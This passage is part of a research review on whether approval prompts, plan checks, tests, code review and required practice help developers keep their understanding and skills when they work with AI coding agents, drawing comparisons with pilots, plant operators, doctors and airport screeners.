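A forcing step could also make people examine an agent's plan before approving it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on writing tasks with 214 participants. The AI gave each person a plan and a draft based on it, and three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

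People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with people who answered the what-if question. Their advantage over the control group could be due to chance, and that is the comparison that matters to a team deciding whether to add a step at all.

The paper's more detailed statistical analysis contradicts its simple averages. The assumptions group was the most accurate on average, but the analysis gives it significantly worse odds of accurate feedback than the control group. The analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the averages show them doing worse. The outcome variable may have been reversed by mistake, in which case the analysis would favour the assumptions question. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the result is a poor basis for a guardrail.

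The interviews with 12 other people suggest a more modest benefit. Some ignored the plan until a question made them look at it, and then they also went back to the source material. One didn't know how to start checking a draft until the assumptions question led them to notice that the AI had relied on information nobody had given it. A developer approving a plan for the enrolment button could use the same question to check whether "show the course at once" assumes that every save succeeds.

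Participants' ratings again did not match the measured effects. They found the two questions together more helpful than the assumptions question alone, even though the combination did not measurably improve their judgment.

### What remains after a week or more

Neither the meal experiment nor the one on AI plans tested people after taking the AI away. Kazemitabaar and Su did, but in the same session and on closely related material. The hint-writing experiment covered a slightly longer period, with a course test at the end of the four weeks. Students who had worked alone scored 5.70 out of 10, those who had tried first scored 5.67, and those who could open the AI's hint at any time scored 4.75.

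These differences could easily be chance. The comparison included only 55 students, partly because a mistake in the syllabus led some to think the test was optional. The two short activities were also a small part of a four-week course. If the differences are real, trying first prevented a loss but did not produce a gain, much like the hint-only tutor in the Turkish mathematics experiment.

*AI Cosmos* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, reports a programming experiment comparing an ordinary chatbot, the same AI model acting as a tutor, and the team's own system. In the team's system, students discuss a problem with several AI characters and write, run and debug code in the same place. Neither the tutor nor the team's system would give complete solutions. In two training sessions, students solved a problem with their assigned AI, then a similar one with help only if they needed it,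 and then another by themselves. A week later they took a contest-style test with two new problems, presumably without AI.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Tutor | AI Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 100) | 61.5 | 49.8 | 68.0 |
| Problems essentially solved (out of 2) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.11 |

The differences in average score were not statistically significant. Two programming experts, who didn't know which group each student was in, also judged whether each program used the right method. By that measure, AI Cosmos users did significantly better than tutor users, but the paper doesn't establish a clear advantage over the ordinary chatbot. Only 54 of the 140 recruits were in the final comparison. Some of the others already knew the material, but if struggling students tended to leave, the results may not apply to them.

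The tutor withheld the solution, which is a common idea of a guardrail for learning, but its users did no better than people who could ask for complete code, and perhaps worse. Withholding answers may be of little use unless students also get to build something, see it fail and repair it. Another possible reason is that everyone, including the ordinary chatbot group, had to solve the last problem in each session independently, with full marks, before they could continue. That practice may matter more than how the AI behaves beforehand.

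The same team tested retention after a longer delay with students preparing for a bar exam. Immediately after studying, the 37 students with AI Cosmos had improved by 22.8 points, compared with 15.7 for the 37 with an ordinary chatbot. Four weeks later, in a smaller sample of 18 per group, the gains were 18.9 and 14.7 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups kept most of what they had learned, which is encouraging about retention in general, but the results don't show that the more demanding system made the learning last longer.

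### Learning modes in coding tools

Some products already include a mode that leaves more of the work to the user. Claude Code's Learning style is one of the few such modes built into a working coding agent, but none of these experiments tested it. The closest technique they tested is probably Interactive-Pseudo-Code, in which students wrote the whole program from an outline. It wasn't among the three best techniques in Kazemitabaar's small comparison.

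Other tools turn the AI's answer into an exercise. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe CodeAid, which gives students an outline of a solution instead of the code, and CodeTailor, which gives them the solution as scrambled lines to put in order. In an evaluation by its designers, CodeTailor improved learning compared with showing students the code. The puzzle group in the seven-technique experiment also scored fairly high. Such puzzles suit short exercises better than professional work, because unscrambling a 2,000-line change would be impractical.

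The tutor in the essay experiment was Google Gemini's Guided Learning mode. People kept using it even after they could ask for finished text. They may have liked it, or they may not have bothered to switch, since the chatbot stayed in tutor mode by default. If inertia explains it, the default setting matters a lot. Claude Code's Learning style is optional, so the people who turn it on are probably those who already want to learn. The developers with the most to gain from it, those who would otherwise delegate everything, are the least likely to choose it.

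## Do approval prompts, tests and code review teach the people who use them?

Approval prompts probably teach people almost nothing about code. Tests and code review can teach a good deal, but mainly when people have to work out what the code should do or why it fails, and coding agents increasingly do that work too. Most of the evidence is about how people behave at these steps, such as how often they approve or comment. Very little measures what they knew afterwards, so any conclusion about learning is partly inference.

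### Approval prompts and habituation

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code covers mostly harmless commands, but people seem to let most of the dangerous ones through as well. According to the blog Hyrax's summary of Anthropic data, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an AI classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053.

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. These figures are no evidence that prompts train people to spot danger, though tiredness could have hidden some learning. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since it published the data to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier.

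Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue. Research on security warnings predicts a similar effect, called habituation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, and that in studies of Android phones, users paid limited attention to permission requests and had a limited understanding of them.

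Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 others. About a third of those who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One in five said they approved requests by default. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with how few dangerous commands the testers caught.

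People may still learn from prompts what an agent normally does. In the survey, 64% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests, and 77% at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A sense of what is normal could help an overseer notice when something is wrong. But it is knowledge of the agent, not the code, and the testers' results suggest it isn't very reliable.

Prompts also give people little to learn from. Most show a single line with the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Someone who approves it learns nothing about the script and usually doesn't find out whether approving it was a good decision. Approval prompts lack both features of the most promising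 techniques in Kazemitabaar's experiment, which made students predict something and then showed them whether they were right.

Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve the problem. In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who wrote their own rules stopped fewer actions outside the agent's task than those who were asked to approve each action or who left the decision to an AI reviewer. They set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back.

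Showing fewer prompts is more promising. Anthropic reports that running commands in a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. If repetition causes habituation, people should pay more attention to the prompts that remain, although Anthropic's figure doesn't measure attention. Whether a team can safely remove prompts depends on what replaces them, but the team probably loses very little learning.

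### Plans and milestones

Approving a plan can take much more thought. In interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers said they broke tasks into small pieces and asked the agent to justify choices such as proposing two classes. One sometimes wrote the most important part of the code into the plan. Research on the generation effect and self-explanation suggests that such effort should improve memory and understanding, but interviews can't show whether it did.

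People mostly learn from a plan how the program is supposed to work. Several of the developers then assumed that the agent had followed the plan, and relied on the plan when they reviewed the result. For the enrolment button, the plan might include removing the course from the list if the save fails, and the agent might leave out that code. A developer who had thought carefully about the plan would then understand the intended program quite well, but would wrongly expect the actual program to remove the course.

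Reading all the code isn't always enough either. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another developer read every line because colleagues in meetings would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. That expectation resembles the warning of a memory test in the picture-copying experiment, which nearly eliminated the memory loss from offloading. A team might get some of the benefit of a comprehension gate by making sure somebody will ask about the code.

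Many developers would like an agent to check in with them at milestones. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Twelve were concerned about losing their understanding of their codebase, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. The paper also cites an experiment in which 81% of 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. Neither result shows whether milestone check-ins preserve understanding, and people in several of the experiments on cognitive forcing and AI tutoring were poor judges of what helped them.

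Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to check in with a developer. It asks less often after the developer has approved similar changes, and more often after refusals. In the paper's evaluation, which used invented developers, an approval rate of at least 90% counted as a preference for fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user exceeds that rate, and some of those users are probably clicking without reading. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

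Hedwig's approach looks like fading, but it depends on the developer's trust in the agent rather than their ability. A developer who approves everything without understanding it will get fewer check-ins, and so fewer chances to learn. Fading in the educational sense would require some sign that the developer can manage without the check-ins.

*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), an experiment with 24 developers, compared GitHub Copilot's Ask mode, which answers questions, with its Agent mode on tasks for newcomers to an existing codebase. The agent reduced average completion time by 62% but did not significantly improve correctness, and developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. Appelt and Glauben worry that this shift will erode skills, but they measured productivity, workload and behaviour, not skill. The concern is still reasonable because newcomers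 normally learn how a system works through their first tasks, so some of the time saved may have been time they would have spent learning.

### Tests and the running program

A test can help someone judge code without teaching them anything. Suppose the developer and the agent agree on a test that makes the database reject a save and checks that the course disappears from the list. The developer can now reject a program that fails the test without reading its code. This improves oversight, but the developer still might not be able to find the missing `await` or think of a failed save in the next program.

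Developers probably learn more from writing a test or diagnosing a failure than from confirming a test that the agent suggests. Confirming one may still expose a misunderstanding about what the program should do.

Some developers want to rely almost entirely on tests. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees has the agent run agreed tests and show the results, because results are easier to review than code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the program as a black box and let the AI rewrite it whenever the requirements changed. People would then get practice in describing what software should do, but no longer in reading its code. That may be worthwhile for a small program with clear requirements. It is riskier when the tests leave something out, because noticing the omission often takes knowledge of how the program works.

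People also check an agent's work by using the program. For *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues recorded the screens and brain activity of 11 students in two 20-minute sessions each. The students used Copilot's chat in one session and the Cursor agent in the other. They worked on their own project in one session and an unfamiliar web application in the other. The researchers divided each session into cycles that ran from one prompt to the next.

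| What the students did | Share of chat cycles | Share of agent cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Read code in their own project | 73% | 29% |
| Read code in the unfamiliar project | 62% | 34% |
| Looked at the running program, in either project | 47% | 83% |

The most striking comparison, 73% against 29%, is between six students who used the chat on their own project and five others who used the agent on theirs. But students also read code much less with the agent when the researchers compared each person's two sessions, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

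The 29% needs another qualification because the researchers counted looking at a diff as reading the AI's output, not as reading code. Some students may therefore have seen the changed lines without opening the file. Even so, students seem to have relied mostly on the program's behaviour, since their most common cycle with the agent went straight from prompting to running the program.

The students also asked the agent less often how the code worked. They did so in almost a quarter of their chat prompts, but in only 6% of agent prompts on the unfamiliar project and none on their own projects. On their own projects, they reported errors or test output in 24% of chat prompts, compared with 7% of agent prompts. This fits the idea that agents take over diagnosis that people might learn from, although these percentages come from only about 30 prompts per tool.

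Schutz and colleagues did not measure comprehension, so their study can't show that agent users understood less. It does show a way of checking that would miss the fault in the enrolment function, because the program appears to work perfectly on a fast connection.

Their conclusions about the brain are less secure than those about behaviour. They argue that the agent left students indifferent to the outcome and did not reduce their mental load. But the brain recordings were noisy, only three students had usable ones from working with the agent on their own project, and the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. In Appelt and Glauben's experiment, the agent reduced workload scores on a standard questionnaire by 57%. An agent could make work feel easier without reducing mental effort, but the brain-recording study is too small to establish that.

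Checking AI-written code also depends on what people already know. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students who built software in teams over eight weeks. Some students knew too little to notice mistakes in the AI's code, and added code that appeared to work but failed later. The paper concludes that verification is a skill as well as a behaviour. If so, a rule requiring everyone to test AI-written code will help most where people already know what to test. However, the diaries are self-reported, and the course did not compare different rules.

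### Code review when the author is an agent

When colleagues review one another's code, the reviewer can learn how a part of the system now works, and the author can learn from the reviewer's comments. One practitioner source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues calls knowledge transfer the primary outcome of code review.

Code review doesn't always teach well, even between people. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of review comments contained suggestions without explanations. A programmer can follow such a suggestion without learning why it is better.

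When an agent writes the code, much of the exchange may disappear. A reviewer might explain why the screen has to wait for the database, and the developer who submitted the change might pass the comment straight to the agent. The agent fixes the code, and the developer may never think about the explanation. The team can add the lesson to the agent's instructions, which may prevent the same mistake, but nobody learns from them without reading them.

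The reviewer can still learn by reading the change, but this may take more work than before. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. One described their understanding of the agent's code as "very surface level" and had spent quite a while trying to adjust a font size.

The largest dataset on reviewers' behaviour comes from open-source projects. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects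 declined over roughly the same months, so reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents more would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, which may have improved their code, but the researchers had no measure of its quality.

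The reviewers may also have learned from the work. Somebody who has reviewed 50 pull requests from the same agent probably knows its usual mistakes and can check for them quickly. The data could mean that reviewers became less careful, more skilled or both. To find out which, researchers would need to know how many faults the reviewers missed.

Review time is no better as a measure of attention. The typical wait for review after a pull request was opened rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software company Faros AI in which review time rose by 441%. If much of that increase is also waiting, it isn't evidence that reviewers are studying the code more closely.

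Shorter review comments leave less for other people to learn from, even if the reviewers were right to write less. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest using review as a comprehension gate, in which the reviewer asks the person who submitted the change to explain its reasoning and assumptions. They advise treating a missing explanation as a gap to close before merging, not a reason to reject the change. This would restore some of the conversation between colleagues, and a person can ask better follow-up questions than a fixed form. But it would also take up reviewers' already scarce time.

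### Rules that teams and projects have adopted

Teams have begun to write rules for AI-assisted work well ahead of the research. Tavantzis and colleagues collected 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, including 58 articles by practitioners and 11 by companies. The sources describe experience and opinion, with some examples and data, but the review doesn't test whether the practices work. Many of them respond to the same blog post by Storey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 76 independent sources would be.

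Practitioners often recommend comprehension gates. One source recommends that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before the team releases it. Another describes an agent that quizzes the developer on a change and blocks them from saving it to the project's history until they can explain it. A third requires the code's author to explain what happens when something goes wrong and why they chose this approach. For the enrolment function, this requirement would cover the failed save without revealing where a bug might be.

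Other rules limit how much work people hand over to AI. One developer never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Another writes the outline of each function, including its inputs and outputs, and lets the AI fill in the rest. Some practitioners set aside time to program without AI, and several leave important design decisions to people.

These rules have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

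| Rule | Evidence that it helps people understand or learn |
|---|---|
| Explain a change before merging it | Sankaranarayanan's experiment with novices, and practitioners' experience |
| Keep changes small | Practitioners' experience, and a correlation between shorter programs and better comprehension in the tic-tac-toe experiment |
| Write the outline by hand | Practitioners' experience, and indirect support from the generation effect |
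| Program regularly without AI | Practitioners' experience, and indirect support from experiments in which people without AI learned more |
| Rotate reviewers or code ownership | Practitioners' experience |

Small changes are probably the easiest of these to defend, since they also make mistakes easier to find and undo. But they don't guarantee that people will pay attention. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their interviewees rarely watched the agent partly because its tasks were small, so each one finished quickly and seemed simple.

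Practitioners also describe signs that a team's understanding is declining. People approve changes after confirming only that the tests pass, or paste error messages into a chatbot without first guessing the cause. They avoid parts of the system they no longer trust. The team takes longer to recover from failures and has to reverse changes because nobody understood an unusual case. One source suggests a quarterly audit in which two engineers try to explain each frequently changed, AI-written file.

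The behavioural signs are plausible, and a team can look for them with little effort. The reliability figures are harder to interpret, because a team that releases twice as much code may have more failures even if everyone understands the code as well as before. Slow recovery can also have purely technical causes.

Open-source projects face a slightly different problem because they receive code from strangers. The Linux kernel requires contributors to label AI-assisted work and does not let an AI agent give the formal sign-off, according to *Vibe Coding*. These rules make a person responsible for the change but don't check whether they understand it. The Rust programming language project bans "vibecoded" contributions. If it uses the word as Willison does, contributors may still submit AI-written code that they have reviewed, tested and understood. Google Summer of Code, a programme for new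 open-source contributors, reportedly requires participants to explain their work, though the source is an AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *The AI Comprehension Gap Tracks Presence, Not Authorship* (2026).

A rule like this can protect a project without teaching anyone. Contributors who expect questions may study their changes more carefully, but people who can't explain their code may stop contributing. The remaining contributors would give better explanations in either case, so a project would have to follow the same contributors over time to find out whether its rule had taught them.

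Amazon's 90-day period of two-person review also began as a way to prevent damage. In March 2026 the company had two major outages within a few days and lost about 120,000 orders in the first. According to *Vibe Coding*, an internal document mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" in connection with a series of recent incidents, while Amazon publicly disputed that AI was the cause and blamed misconfigured access controls.

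The extra review may have spread knowledge of critical systems to more people, particularly if the reviewers had time to ask questions. It may also have encouraged each person to rely on the other. A fall in outages would be good evidence that the rule had worked, but Amazon would have to test the reviewers to find out whether they had learned anything.

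## How do supervisors in other fields keep or lose their skills?

People who supervise automation seem to keep well-practised hand skills for a long time, but they get worse at keeping track of what is happening and at diagnosing faults. Regular practice without the automation probably helps, provided it exercises the thinking as well as the routine. Most of the evidence comes from pilots and doctors, and much of it is observational, so it only suggests what might happen to programmers.

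### The operator kept for the rare failure

Long before coding agents, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the computer and take over when something went wrong. The operators therefore stopped practising the work but still had to do it when it was hardest.

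Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. An experienced operator does this smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for years may be a beginner again. When they take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant's odd behavior comes from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

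Knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were "riding on their skills" from years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills. Many experienced developers who now review agents' code are in the same position as that first group, while a junior developer who has always worked with an agent is closer to the later generations.

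Bainbridge also describes an early guardrail in which managers made operators write instrument readings in a log to keep them attentive. But people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, they can click through approval prompts without noticing what they are approving.

Most of this is argument supported by earlier studies, not a new experiment, and the comparison with software is limited. A plant operator may have seconds or minutes to react, whereas a developer can often restore the previous version of a program and then spend a day looking for the missing `await`. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and the nearest equivalent in software is restoring an old version. This makes a slow diagnosis less dangerous, but somebody still has to find the fault, and the old code won't bring back enrolments that the database never stored.

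### Losing track is different from losing skill

People who are not directly controlling a system notice faults later and are less able to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) attributes this to lapses of attention, too much trust in the computer, a poor grasp of the current situation, and declining manual skills.

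Skill decay takes much longer than the other three. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. People who had been relying on the system took longer to decide after the failure, and this delay was associated with a poor grasp of the situation. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from working on the problem to monitoring the system's solution. The experiment was too short for anyone to forget how to navigate, so it shows that people can lose track of a task while their skills are still intact.

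Automation can also hide the signs that help supervisors follow what is happening. In the 1980s, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for an engine problem, so the crew did not realise how serious it was. The plane fell thousands of feet before they recovered control. A coding agent that repairs its own errors before anyone sees them may hide a weak design in the same way, although the consequences are usually much less sudden.

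One proposed remedy is to divide the work differently between person and computer. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear moving targets from a screen under ten arrangements, ranging from full manual control to full automation. Students cleared the most targets when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They did less well when they and the computer worked out the strategy together.

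This resembles a developer who writes the plan and has an agent write the code. The students' good results seem to support plan approval, but they came while the automation was working. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a related paper on the same approach, reports that people had more trouble recovering from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the task themselves. A team could therefore choose the division of labour that produces the best results in normal operation and be less prepared when the automation fails.

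The evidence on sharing work with automation is not settled. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically tested whether a medium degree of automation protects people's performance, and that the results were mixed. Tests in which students clear targets for ten minutes at a time also can't show what happens to a professional's skills over a year.

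### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Flying provides better evidence about skill. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. They could still control the aircraft fairly well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and at the other mental work of flying.

Airline pilots keep flying, but automation does much of the work for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without various automated systems. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

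The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the plane by hand. While flying an arrival by hand, they went off course on only one of 96 occasions. They missed their assigned speed or altitude somewhat more often than with the autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director turned off. A flight director shows pilots which way to steer, so without it they have to work that out from the basic instruments.

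The pilots did much worse on navigation, which required them to fly an approach using older radio equipment instead of the computer that normally follows the route. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the radio, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four read out an instruction to descend and then did not descend. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

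Most of the serious errors happened because pilots did not regularly check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly turned off the system that would have warned the pilots about them.

| | Wrong altitude | Wrong heading | Wrong airspeed |
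|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Compared other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Strayed off altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 75% | 38% | 94% |

The pilots were very good at noticing that something was wrong, less reliable at diagnosing it and often slow to correct it. When the airspeed reading was wrong, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. Teams that measure only whether reviewers notice something odd could easily miss similar weaknesses in diagnosis and correction.

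The experiment can't prove that automation caused the errors, because Casner and colleagues hadn't tested the same pilots earlier or compared them with pilots who had flown without automation. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. The navigation errors are easier to attribute to lack of practice, because all 16 pilots had trained extensively with the radio equipment and none still practised navigating with it alone.

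Attention seems to matter too. Pilots who more often reported thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors and set off the stall warning more often. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flies lose more skill. That is plausible, but these pilots may also have been less attentive during the test, and 16 people are too few to separate the explanations.

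### How well does hand control really last?

Other studies are less reassuring about hand-flying skills. Ebbatson and colleagues, whose 2010 study Casner and colleagues cite, found that airline pilots' handling was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. *Flying the Needles* measured how far pilots strayed from the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

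Part of the disagreement probably comes from how skill was measured. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot strayed far enough to matter, such as by more than 300 feet. Average deviation from a radio beam also reflects smaller losses of precision. A pilot can be rusty by that measure and still be safe by Casner's, at least in ordinary conditions.

The comparison with aviation strongly supports the prediction that programmers who use agents will forget how to diagnose code, but it gives less support to the prediction that they will remember how to write it. Keeping track of a program's state is much like keeping track of an aircraft's position, since both require people to update a mental picture and compare it with what they see. In the enrolment function, for example, the developer has to remember that the screen already shows the course while the database may not have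 stored it.

The first half is doubtful because writing syntax is not really a hand skill. Remembering where `await` goes is closer to recalling a procedure, which people in the 1971 study forgot fairly quickly. So developers may forget syntax sooner than pilots forget how to control an aircraft. This matters less because a developer can look up syntax in seconds, but can't look up why this particular program loses courses.

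Both predictions apply to people who already had the skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce basic training, because hand-flying skills last only when pilots have learned them well. A team with many junior developers therefore has to ask whether they are learning the skill, as well as whether senior developers are keeping it.

### A small drop in doctors' detection rates

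Doctors may lose skills much sooner. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems analyse the video and mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared how well doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

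In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This study comes closer to testing working professionals without assistance than anything in the programming research. It also involved real patients, for whom a missed adenoma can be serious. But the centres did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period, so something else may have changed at the same time.

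Workload is an obvious possible explanation. The doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the second period, when the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI during the same months would have helped rule out both explanations.

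Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone who has done 2,000 examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when the AI was off. That would be just as bad for patients but easier to reverse, perhaps with a reminder or a few sessions without AI. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by withdrawing the AI for longer and measuring how quickly detection rates recovered.

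For programmers, the study is mainly a warning that performance without AI can change sooner than expected. Finding an adenoma is a visual search, more like noticing a suspicious line of code than working out why a system fails. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer could still design or repair a program.

### Required checks of the automation

Aviation has guardrails for people who supervise automation. Under standard procedure, the crew should make their own rough calculation when the flight computer works out where to begin the descent, and should check any new course it sets against a chart. Both steps require more of a person than an approval prompt does, and the rough calculation is much like having to predict what code will do before seeing the answer.

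If pilots did these checks carefully on every flight, they would regularly practice navigation. Yet nearly all of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment made significant errors when they had to navigate without the computer. Either the checks don't preserve the skill or many pilots don't do them carefully. The researchers did not observe the pilots at work, but the link with mind-wandering makes the second explanation fairly likely.

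They suggest more active monitoring as a possible remedy, but are unsure whether people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge was more pessimistic, and pointed out that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for much more than half an hour. So a rule that tells developers to "review carefully" probably won't preserve much skill by itself. Requiring them to write down a prediction has a better chance, because somebody can check whether they did it.

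### Required manual practice

The most direct way to prevent skill loss is to have people do the work themselves from time to time. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift. US rules limit how long pilots can go without practice. As of 2014, a pilot could fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without practice, but the limit for flying on instruments, which is mentally harder, was six months.

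Regulators also encourage airline pilots to turn the automation off. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration published a safety alert asking airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when conditions were suitable, such as when the workload was low. The alert is only advice, and airlines decide how much practice is enough.

The evidence for manual practice is mostly that pilots who had flown more recently performed better. This is consistent with practice preserving skill, but airlines did not randomly assign pilots to short-haul and long-haul routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The evidence also concerns hand control, while Casner and colleagues saw the worst problems elsewhere.

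Casner and colleagues' results suggest that pilots can easily practise the wrong thing. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, so they moved the controls themselves but followed a computer's steering cues. The researchers think this probably isn't enough to keep even the pilots' instrument-reading sharp. Retyping an agent's code has the same weakness, because the programmer doesn't have to work out what to write.

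A more useful exercise for a programmer would be to find the cause of a reported fault, such as the vanishing courses, without AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly propose that organisations have people regularly do their underlying work without AI and rotate them between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. These proposals draw on earlier research, but the paper does not test them.

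The main drawback of practice is the time it takes. Half a day every two weeks would take up 5% of a developer's working hours, and the developer would also lose whatever extra work the agent would have produced in that time. But practice is much safer for programmers than for pilots carrying passengers, because programmers can work on a copy of the system. Some people may also welcome the chance to practice, since Bainbridge mentions a plant where operators switched to manual control during the night shift unless managers were present.

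### Simulators and repeated tests

Airlines also regularly send pilots back to a simulator to practise emergencies and prove they can handle them. This is the closest thing in aviation to a comprehension gate, because a pilot who fails can't simply carry on flying passengers. It tests performance instead of asking for an explanation.

The practice does not always carry over to unfamiliar problems. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine with any of the three faults. A comparison this small can't rule out a benefit, but Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't teach pilots how to approach a new one.

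An earlier experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams supports this suspicion. Airline pilots responded well to emergencies that happened as they did in training. When the same kinds of emergency came as a surprise, their responses were slower and varied much more, so passing the standard test had not shown how well they would handle a surprise.

VibeCheck, the comprehension gate that always asked about state updates, has an extreme form of this weakness. Bainbridge foresaw the difficulty with simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies, and an instructor can help by using faults that only the instructor knows about. Bainbridge also thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

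High-quality flight simulators are expensive, but not every skill needs one. Bainbridge argued that a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. Programmers rarely need fast reactions. A broken copy of their own software is about as realistic as a simulator can be, and it costs little to make. The larger expense is having someone design new faults, since people soon learn the old ones.

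### False threats in airport X-rays

Airport security has to deal more directly with the rarity of failures, because a screener may look at bags for years without seeing a bomb. Software called threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the threat, the software reveals that it was artificial. It also alerts screeners when they miss one.

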